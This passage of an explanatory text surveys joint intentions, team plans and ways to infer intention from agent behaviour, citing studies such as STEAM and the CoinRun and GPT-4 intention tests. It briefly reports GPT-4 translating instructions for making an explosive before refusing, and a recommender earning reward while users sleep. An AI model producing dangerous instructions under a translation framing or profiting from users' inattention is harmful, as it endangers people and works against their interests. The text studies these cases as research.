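In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built such conditions into a game. In each round, the agents propose their own next actions, see one another's proposals, and accept or reject the whole set. If everyone accepts, the environment makes them act as they proposed. Otherwise they choose freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents propose to cooperate, accept only if the other also proposed to cooperate, and defect if there is no deal. An agent that instead proposes to defect or rejects the deal gets −2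 at best, rather than −1. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so learners could get stuck there.

In their learning method, each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to accept. An optional training term discourages proposals that would leave anyone worse off than having no deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation almost every time, for a combined payoff of −2. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

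In another game, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, so no single-round deal can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues allowed deals covering several rounds, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

They also tested larger groups with a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pool grow by half. The last column of the table assumes that the agents share the pool equally.

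| Agents | Proposals that everyone accepted | Total gain | Gain if everyone contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. The agents nearly always agree, but the groups of five and ten achieve only about 80% and 73% of the possible gain. The result for five agents is about what four contributors and one free rider would produce. In that case, each contributor gets back 1.5 × 4/5 = 1.2 for every 1 it puts in, so it still has a reason to accept the deal.

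The environment enforces every deal, so the agents learn which commitments to make but never have to decide whether to keep one. Each agent maximises an ordinary scalar reward. The commitments are part of the rules of the game, which let all the agents see the proposals and prevent any of them from backing out.

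## Joint intentions in teams

Agents that want the same thing have no motive to back out of a deal, so nobody has to enforce it. Their joint work can still fail if one of them learns something the others don't know.

Suppose the courier and a second robot, the porter, are carrying a table up the stairs to a customer's flat. The courier goes first and the porter holds the lower end. Each intends to carry its end as long as the other does the same, and each knows that the other intends this. At the top, the courier sees that the table is too wide for the door. It can't go on intending something it believes impossible, so it puts down its end and leaves for its next job while the porter is still holding the lower end. Nothing in the courier's intention required it to tell the porter that the table won't fit.

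The attempt can fail even if the table fits. If the courier stops to improve its grip, the porter may conclude that the job is impossible and give up. If the courier foresees this, it may keep going even when its grip is slipping. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) makes this argument about two drivers in a convoy, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home. The paper concludes that matching individual intentions don't make a team, even if everyone knows about them and behaves considerately.

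### Joint persistent goals

Their solution extends the persistent goal, which a single agent keeps until it believes the goal achieved or impossible. The simplest extension treats the team as one agent and replaces belief with mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The pair would then keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But when the courier alone sees the narrow door, it has to drop the goal at once, before any such mutual belief exists, so by this definition the robots never had a joint goal. Letting either robot drop the goal as soon as it is unsure of the other would not help, because any doubt would then end the agreement.

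Levesque and colleagues therefore require only a weak goal to persist. Agent x has p as a weak goal, relative to its partner y, in any of these cases:

- x wants p and doesn't believe that it has come about;
- x believes that p has come about, and wants x and y to believe this mutually;
- x believes that p never will come about, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

If MB stands for mutual belief between x and y, and UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a is true, a joint persistent goal is

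JPG(x, y, p) = MB(¬p) ∧ MB(both want p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p), MB(both have p as a weak goal))

The full definition also lets the pair drop the goal once they mutually believe that their reason for it no longer holds.

With this goal, the courier at the narrow door gives up on getting the table in but acquires the goal of making this mutually known, so it tells the porter. If the courier stops only to improve its grip, the porter can carry on, because it can rely on the courier to tell it if the work is pointless. Levesque and colleagues prove that each member of the pair also has p as an individual persistent goal. But neither is committed to doing its part regardless of the other. If the porter's arm breaks, the courier may refuse to lift its end, because lifting one end achieves nothing.

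The theory assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief, which is doubtful if they communicate over an unreliable radio. The courier can't be sure that its message arrived until the porter replies, and then the porter can't be sure that its reply arrived. Nair and Tambe (2005) note in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* that practical systems approximate mutual belief by requiring an agent to believe only that everyone on the team believes something.

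A joint persistent goal also differs from a promise. Suppose the porter loses interest halfway up and walks away. It has failed to keep its weak goal, so by the definition the robots never had a joint persistent goal. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* argues for a different notion of joint commitment, in which the partners have obligations to one another and each needs the others' agreement to leave early. On that account, the porter has wronged the courier. A designer who wants to record such wrongs needs a social commitment as well as the joint goal.

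### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, start from the plan instead of the goal. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. To have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, the two must mutually believe in some way of making the dinner. Each must also intend that they make it and that the other succeeds with their own dish. Kate needs an individual plan for the appetizer, Dan needs one for the lasagne, and they need a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert.

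Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. In their example, Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually to doing it. She can only intend that Dan's lasagne succeed. This intention keeps her from taking the one pan he needs and gives her a reason to help him and keep him informed, but it doesn't require her to look for lasagne recipes.

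The plan can be incomplete. For example, Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having a recipe. If nobody has taken on a task yet, all the members consider intending that someone do it, which can lead one of them to volunteer or persuade somebody else to do it.

The two theories give agents different reasons to communicate, as Tambe (1997) explains in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. When the courier knows that the table is through the door, a joint persistent goal directly requires it to make this known. With a SharedPlan, it first has to work out that the robots must now put the table down, and that the porter can't do its part without knowing that the table is through. This takes more reasoning, but it can also produce other useful messages, such as a warning about a tight turn on the stairs.

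Neither theory includes the probability that a plan will work. Grosz and Kraus require agents to believe that they can do whatever they intend. They concede that this requirement is too strong and that probabilities would be better, but say they had found no suitable computational model.

### From theory to simulated helicopters

Jennings built GRATE*, one of the first working systems based on joint intentions, to manage the transport of electricity. Its three agents committed to a common plan as well as a common goal, because agents pursuing the same goal in different ways can undo one another's work. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that in Jennings's 1995 experiments this approach wasted less of the team's effort than competing methods.

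Tambe turned to joint intentions after a series of failures with simulated attack helicopters. The pilots were programs with hand-written coordination rules for particular situations. In one case, the commander broke off a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Tambe's system STEAM replaced the special cases with 283 general rules. Agents normally start a team task only after everyone has confirmed it, and a member that finds the task finished or impossible must tell the team. Agents also track which roles a task depends on and look for a replacement if an essential member fails.

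STEAM doesn't always send the message, because the others may already know. Let B be the team's benefit from ending a task together, τ the probability that the others don't know it has ended, C_mt the cost if they carry on regardless, and C_c the cost of a message. Speaking is worth B − C_c and staying silent is worth B − τC_mt, so an agent speaks only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the porter hasn't noticed the narrow door, and the robots lose 10 if it keeps pushing. The expected loss from silence is 3, so a message is worthwhile only if sending it loses them less than 3. Tambe's agents used only the values "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers.

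Tambe compared STEAM with a cautious team that always sent a message and a reckless one that sent one only if a mistake would be very harmful. Four helicopters flew the attack mission under six sets of conditions, which differed in visibility, the penalty for sending messages and other factors. The STEAM team completed the mission every time. So did the cautious team, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle even in normal conditions. In a transport mission, the reckless team managed with one or two messages, far fewer than STEAM sent, but it went wrong when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point.

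These experiments compare rules for communication and don't measure what joint intentions add, because all three teams had joint intentions. The better evidence for joint intentions is that STEAM dealt with the earlier failures and that its rules were reusable. All 283 rules worked unchanged for the transport mission, and a simulated soccer team used 110 of them.

### A shared reward with a price on messages

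STEAM's rule uses a few rough numbers for each task, so another rule may work better. To check this, Pynadath and Tambe defined a decision problem for the whole team, ⟨S, A, Σ, P, Ω, O, B, R⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example with the table |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | where the table is, how wide the door is |
| A | each agent's actions | lift, push, put down |
| Σ | each agent's messages | "it won't fit" |
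| P | transition probabilities | the chance that a push moves the table |
| Ω | each agent's possible observations | the courier sees the door |
| O | probabilities of those observations | the chance that the porter sees it too |
| B | each agent's possible belief states | all it has seen and heard so far |
| R | the shared reward | the value of a delivery, less the cost of effort and messages |

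In each step, the agents observe, exchange messages and then act. Messages arrive immediately and without errors. The reward has two parts:

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ)

The second part, for messages, is never positive, so a message can only help by changing what the other agents do.

For Pynadath and Tambe, a team is just a group of agents that share a reward and have no private goals. They treat joint commitments and mutual belief as means of earning more reward. This is the kind of reduction the reward hypothesis proposes, since the team's best behavior is whichever joint policy has the highest expected reward.

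Finding that policy may be extremely hard. The next table gives the complexity of deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward within a given number of steps.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even together they may miss something | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
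| Nothing | NP | NP | NP |

Each entry means the problem is among the hardest in that class. A computer can solve any problem in P in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP and PSPACE are probably outside P, and the hardest in NEXP are provably outside it. If sending messages carries no penalty, the agents can tell each other everything and plan like a single agent with many sensors. If it may carry a penalty, the worst case is in the same class as when the agents can't communicate at all.

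### When informing a teammate is worth the cost

Pynadath and Tambe tested the rules for communicating on a team of two simulated helicopters, an escort and a transport. An enemy radar is somewhere on their route. The escort can destroy it, but the transport must fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. The team earns a reward for each step the helicopters spend at their destination, so delay reduces the total reward. After destroying the radar, the escort can send the message "clear".

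They varied the penalty for sending the message from 0 to 1 and the transport's ability to see the destruction itself from 0 (never) to 1 (always), both in steps of 0.1. For each of these 121 combinations, they compared four rules with a "locally optimal" policy, which calculates, when the escort first knows that the radar is gone, whether sending the message would raise the team's expected reward.

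| Rule | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always inform, as in Jennings's system | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never inform | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, with a low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, with a medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always informing is worst when messages carry a high penalty and the transport can see for itself, because the escort then loses 1 unit of reward for a message that nobody needs. Silence is worst when the penalty is low and the transport can't see for itself. On average the two rules are about equally bad here, so the joint-intention rule is a poor guide if agents follow it regardless of the penalty.

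STEAM does better, but for any one combination of cost and visibility it either always sends the message or never does. The locally optimal policy also depends on where the transport is. Even a high-cost message is worth sending if the transport still has far to go, because without it the transport would fly slowly for a long time. In many of the combinations, this policy sometimes leaves the transport uninformed. The team then never reaches mutual belief that the radar is gone, but it does better than it would by sending the message.

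Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best policy overall. If the transport is likely to see the destruction, the escort does best to wait one step, watch how fast the transport is flying, and send the message only if it is still flying slowly. The search produced this strategy from the reward and the model of the world alone. The best policy improved on the locally optimal one by only 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most. On the computers of 2002, the search always took more than 150 minutes, while the locally optimal policy took less than five seconds.

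The shared reward therefore gives a more accurate answer about when to speak than the theory of joint intentions does. But computing even the locally optimal policy requires a model of the whole task and an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps. STEAM's rule takes the same short time to apply however long the task is. The rule is also easier to reuse. If the customer asks for the table in a different room, the robots can still follow it, whereas someone would have to recompute the optimal policy.

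### Team plans with gaps for calculation

Nair and Tambe combine the two approaches. A programmer writes the team plan but leaves some decisions to a decision-theoretic model. In their main example, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory by one of three routes. The plan requires scouts to make a route safe while the transports wait for a signal, and it has rules for replacing a lost scout with a transport. It doesn't specify how many helicopters should scout each route, which leaves 84 possibilities for a team of six.

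Nair and Tambe's model is similar to Pynadath and Tambe's, but it adds a list of roles and records each agent's current role in the state, another case of state augmentation. Finding the best way to take on and change roles is still NEXP-complete, even if the role determines everything else an agent does. Nair and Tambe make the problem manageable by choosing only the initial roles and leaving later changes to the team plan.

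The team plan also speeds up the search among these initial roles. Its conditions refer to a few beliefs, such as whether a route is clear, so the program can treat different sequences of observations alike if they lead to the same beliefs. This made the search 12 times faster with seven helicopters. The program can also use the plan's separate stages to calculate an upper limit on the reward for a whole group of allocations, and it skips the group if that limit is below the reward of the best allocation found so far. This made the search another 16 times faster with eight helicopters. Calculating the limits as if no helicopter could fail made it a further 47 times faster with ten. Earlier experiments with models of this kind often used only two agents.

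With six helicopters, a method that ignored all uncertainty sent one scout along the shortest and most dangerous route. A method that allowed for crashes, but assumed that everyone would see them, sent two scouts along the longest and safest route. The full model added a third scout on another route, in case the transports failed to notice that the first two were lost. On average, its allocations got more transports to the destination than the other methods did. Its choice was just as good even when its assumed failure rate for the safest route was up to 15% too low or 10% too high. In a second test, a simulated city with fires and trapped civilians, its allocations were about as good as those of human experts.

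In this design, the reward determines which allocation is best, but the explicit team plan makes the calculation feasible for ten agents. One could describe the result as a single joint policy that maximises reward, without mentioning the plan, but finding that policy without the plan would have required searching a far larger set of policies.

Many designers of newer agents leave such structures out. Agiollo and Omicini criticise this trend in their survey, but accept that it may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. They don't test whether explicit joint intentions would improve teams of language-model agents. The central rule would at least be easy to add to a language model's instructions, because it only requires an agent to tell its partners when it finds that their task is finished, impossible or no longer needed.

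## Finding intentions in observed behaviour

Programmers wrote STEAM's joint intentions into its rules, so anyone can look them up. The intentions of a person or a trained neural network usually have to be inferred from behaviour alone. Behaviour is evidence of an intention if a reward maximiser in the same position would act differently.

### Keeping a destination that has become worse

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for such differences in a simple computer game. Fifty players each moved a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to arrive as quickly and in as few steps as possible, and didn't mention intentions. At each step, the character had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring square the player hadn't chosen.

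In the tenth and last round, the drift followed a fixed rule instead of being random. As soon as a player stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program moved the character one square in the opposite direction. The restaurant the player had first stepped towards was now two steps farther away than the other, but 35 of the 50 players still went there. Cheng and colleagues also ran 50 simulations of an MDP agent that valued both restaurants equally and chose with a little randomness. In none of them did the agent go to the restaurant it had first stepped towards.

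Reward maximisers can look persistent too, as the courier did after one step up a clear road. In the first nine rounds, the MDP agent reached its first choice of restaurant 92% of the time and people reached theirs 96% of the time, mostly because that restaurant was still closer. In the few cases where random drift left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept to their first choice 30 times out of 41, and the MDP agent 26 times out of 52.

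### Giving up options and planning ahead

In the next experiment, walls on the map created a crossroads with two equally short routes. One route led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both restaurants within easy reach. An agent that cares only about arriving has no reason to prefer either route, and the MDP agent showed no preference. The 20 players showed a preference, but only if they had taken a few steps before they reached the crossroads.

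| Steps before the crossroads | Players' choice of the route to a single restaurant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

Cheng and colleagues call this preference self-binding. They repeated the test online with 31 other people, who chose the single-restaurant route 64% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps. These people chose it only 34% of the time when the crossroads came immediately, so they seemed to avoid committing before they had decided. For another 30 people, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so both routes led to both restaurants. The preferences disappeared, which suggests that the layout of the walls had not caused them.

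The map in the last experiment always had two destinations. Whenever a player reached one, it vanished and a new one appeared elsewhere. If the remaining and new destinations were equally far away, players went to the remaining one about 57% of the time. They also set off for it faster, after an average of 353 milliseconds, compared with 405 for the new one. They had apparently chosen their next destination before reaching the current one. But this commitment was weak, since they chose the remaining destination only 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one.

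### Time to think and other people

Two later studies changed the conditions of the first experiment. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, added a pause of two or five seconds after each drift. With either pause, 30% of players kept the original destination, compared with 70% without a pause. These were interim results from 20 people per condition.

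Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, varied the company instead, with 50 people in each condition.

| Setting | Players who kept the original destination |
|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% |
| Someone reading a book in the same room | 86% |
| On a shared map with a program they believed was another player | 88% |
| On a shared map with another person | 92% |

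The size of the bystander's effect is uncertain because results for solitary players varied between studies. The difference between 86% with a bystander and 56% alone is clear, but the study with pauses found 86% with a bystander and 70% alone, which is a borderline difference.

On the shared maps, players had been told that it didn't matter whether they chose the same destination as the program. They still chose a different one in 70% of rounds, though less often when the program was slow to show where it was going. They seemed to treat a visible intention as a claim on the destination.

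### Adding costs to the reward

These experiments rule out one model, in which people care only about reaching a restaurant quickly. A defender of reward maximisation can add something else that people care about.

| Addition to the reward | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing destination | keeping the original destination, preferring the old one | self-binding, the effects of pauses and company |
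| Cost of thinking | keeping the original destination, preferring the old one, the effect of pauses, perhaps self-binding | avoiding commitment at an immediate crossroads, the effect of company |
| Reward for looking consistent | keeping the original destination, self-binding, the effect of company | the effect of pauses |

If each step carries a penalty of 1, any penalty above 2 for changing destination will make players keep their original destination. But the penalty for changing gives them no reason to prefer the route to a single restaurant, since a player who never changes destination arrives just as soon by the other route.

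A wish to avoid mental effort could explain that preference, because the route leaves only one destination to think about. However, finding that route also takes thought. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also describe a result from children that fits this explanation poorly. Six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, stuck to a goal in this way, and children with better control of their attention were more persistent. If persistence were only a way to avoid effort, one might expect more of it from younger children and those with poorer control of their attention.

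A wish to look consistent fits the self-binding results well. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model of an observer to guess destinations from the moves so far, and it identified people's destinations sooner than the MDP agent's. But the bystander was reading a book, so this explanation works only if people act for an imagined audience.

One experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the pause, whether others are watching, and the length of the detour. If players apply a fixed penalty for changing destination, the pause and the onlookers should make no difference, and persistence should end once the detour outweighs the penalty. If players persist because replanning is hard, showing them the shortest route after each drift should remove most of the persistence, whether or not anyone is watching. If they persist because of how they look to others, persistence should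 survive a long pause when others can see the screen, and fall when nobody can.

The penalty for changing destination needs state augmentation, as does the courier's penalty for breaking off an option. Even if the penalty for changing destination predicted all the behaviour in the first experiment, the state would have to include a record of which restaurant each player had been heading for.

### When a reward maximiser intends an outcome

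The reverse question is whether an agent that only maximises expected reward can intend anything. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for such an agent using a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes. One can fix a variable in the model and work out what would happen to the rest.

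Suppose the agent does a when it could have done a′. It intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O belongs to a smallest set Y for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Y fixed as a would make it)

Here EU is expected utility. In words, if the outcomes in Y were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no more reason to do a than a′.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payment at 100, the loss of the garage at −60 and his regret about the car at −5. Starting the fire is then worth 35 to him. The table compares this value with that of doing nothing when some of the results are guaranteed.

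| What happens anyway | Value of doing nothing | Does Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice loses her car | −5 | no |
| The garage burns down, so the insurer pays | 40 | yes |
| The insurer pays | 100 | yes |

Losing the car is a foreseen side effect, because it gives Bob no reason to start the fire. He dislikes losing the garage even more, but he intends that loss as a means to the money. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's treatment of side effects, this test doesn't depend on Bob ever changing his mind about what the fire will do.

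Which results an agent intends can depend on which alternatives its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents.

The choice of alternatives also matters for the courier at the crossroads, where driving north and driving south are both worth 9. If the only alternative to driving north is to stay put, the courier intends to get a load, but if driving south is also an alternative, it intends nothing by driving north, because driving south is just as good even with no outcomes fixed. Bratman's tie between equal options is therefore a problem here too, because the definition identifies reasons for preferring one action to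 another, and a robot that has settled a tie has no such reason.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They consider a program that recommends videos and earns reward while its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program even more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific outcome implies that the program intends only the watching that happens during sleep, because that outcome earns the most reward. Ward and colleagues' definition implies the reverse, because the program can't make the user fall asleep. They prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision was a cause of that outcome.

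They define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and distinguish it from an intention for the future. A maximiser that switches depots for a gain of 0.1 can satisfy their definition at every step without having the stability Bratman describes.

### Guaranteeing the outcome and watching what changes

An observer often doesn't know an agent's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with their definition of intention if the agent acts optimally after every such change and switches policy only to gain utility.

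Researchers have looked for intentions in agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level. When they put the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When instructed to make the user say "banana", it hinted at the fruit until the user said it. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. In a case that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to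 avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change the model's beliefs or preferences.

The test can also miss an intention that a program stores explicitly. The AgentSpeak courier starts a plan to get loaded, and it keeps driving to South as part of that plan even after another robot hands it a load. By this test, the courier never intended to be loaded.

### Measuring intention in a policy

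In a BDI program, an investigator can read the intentions in the code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want something comparable for learned policies, so that after an accident an investigator can look for evidence of intent. They model the situation as an MDP and compute the probability of the event under the agent's policy, P_π, and the highest and lowest probabilities under any reasonable policy, P_max and P_min. They then calculate two numbers:

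scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Scope measures how much the agent could influence the event, and the quotient measures how close it came to making the event as likely as possible. In their example, both numbers are averages over the moments before the event, and the average quotient gives more weight to moments with more scope. If the scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 is evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 is evidence against it.

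Their test case is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so the car could have done little to change the outcome. They therefore generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour, and applied the same analysis to three driving policies.

| Policy | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
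|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The three policies were very hard to tell apart from the original scenario alone. The method needs an accurate model of the environment and can't take account of what the agent believed, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence.

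More basically, the measure doesn't separate intended effects from side effects. If the fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, and the car is otherwise safe, Bob's policy has an intention quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 for destroying it. Investigators could use the measure to find events that an agent made likely, and then use a causal test to check whether those events were its reason for acting.

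### Several goals for the same behaviour

Other measures assess how well a goal explains behaviour as a whole. Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare descriptions of a system as an agent that optimises something with descriptions of it as a device that maps inputs to outputs. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from a particular utility function and measure how well it predicts a policy.

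In an MDP, their measure uses a model agent that tends to choose better actions. In a single choice, the model agent takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)). When β is 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real agent's actions. The score is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to those actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

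Suppose the courier can go north, go south or circle the crossroads. The table shows utilities for two possible goals, where the utility is 1 if the courier achieves the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Observed courier | Score for "load at either depot" | Score for "load at North" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes north | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Tosses a coin between the depots each time | 0.41 | 0.06 |

If a courier wants a load from either depot but has settled on North, the North-only goal predicts its behaviour better than the either-depot goal does. An observer using the measure would then mistake the courier's intention for its goal. A utility function that rewards whatever the courier does would also get the top score of 1.10, so the result depends on which utility functions the observer considers.

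*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully language models use their abilities when given a goal, and found that most of those tested did not use them fully. The researchers supplied the goal, so they did not have to guess it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Observers can still rule out some explanations of behaviour by changing the situation, because three couriers that all drive north on an ordinary day might respond differently to the change.

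| Explanation for driving north | North closes before the courier leaves | Someone hands it a load at the crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a load from North only | stays | drives north |
| It wants any load and has settled on North | drives south | stays |
| It follows the rule "drive north" | drives north | drives north |

These changes help identify the goal, but they don't show whether the courier has an intention or just a fixed way of breaking ties. To tell these apart, an observer has to vary the past while keeping the present the same. The engineered drift in the first experiment came close to this by putting players in a square that someone heading for the other restaurant might also have reached. Most of them still went to their original destination. A reward that depends only on the player's current square can't explain why two players in that square would prefer different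 restaurants.
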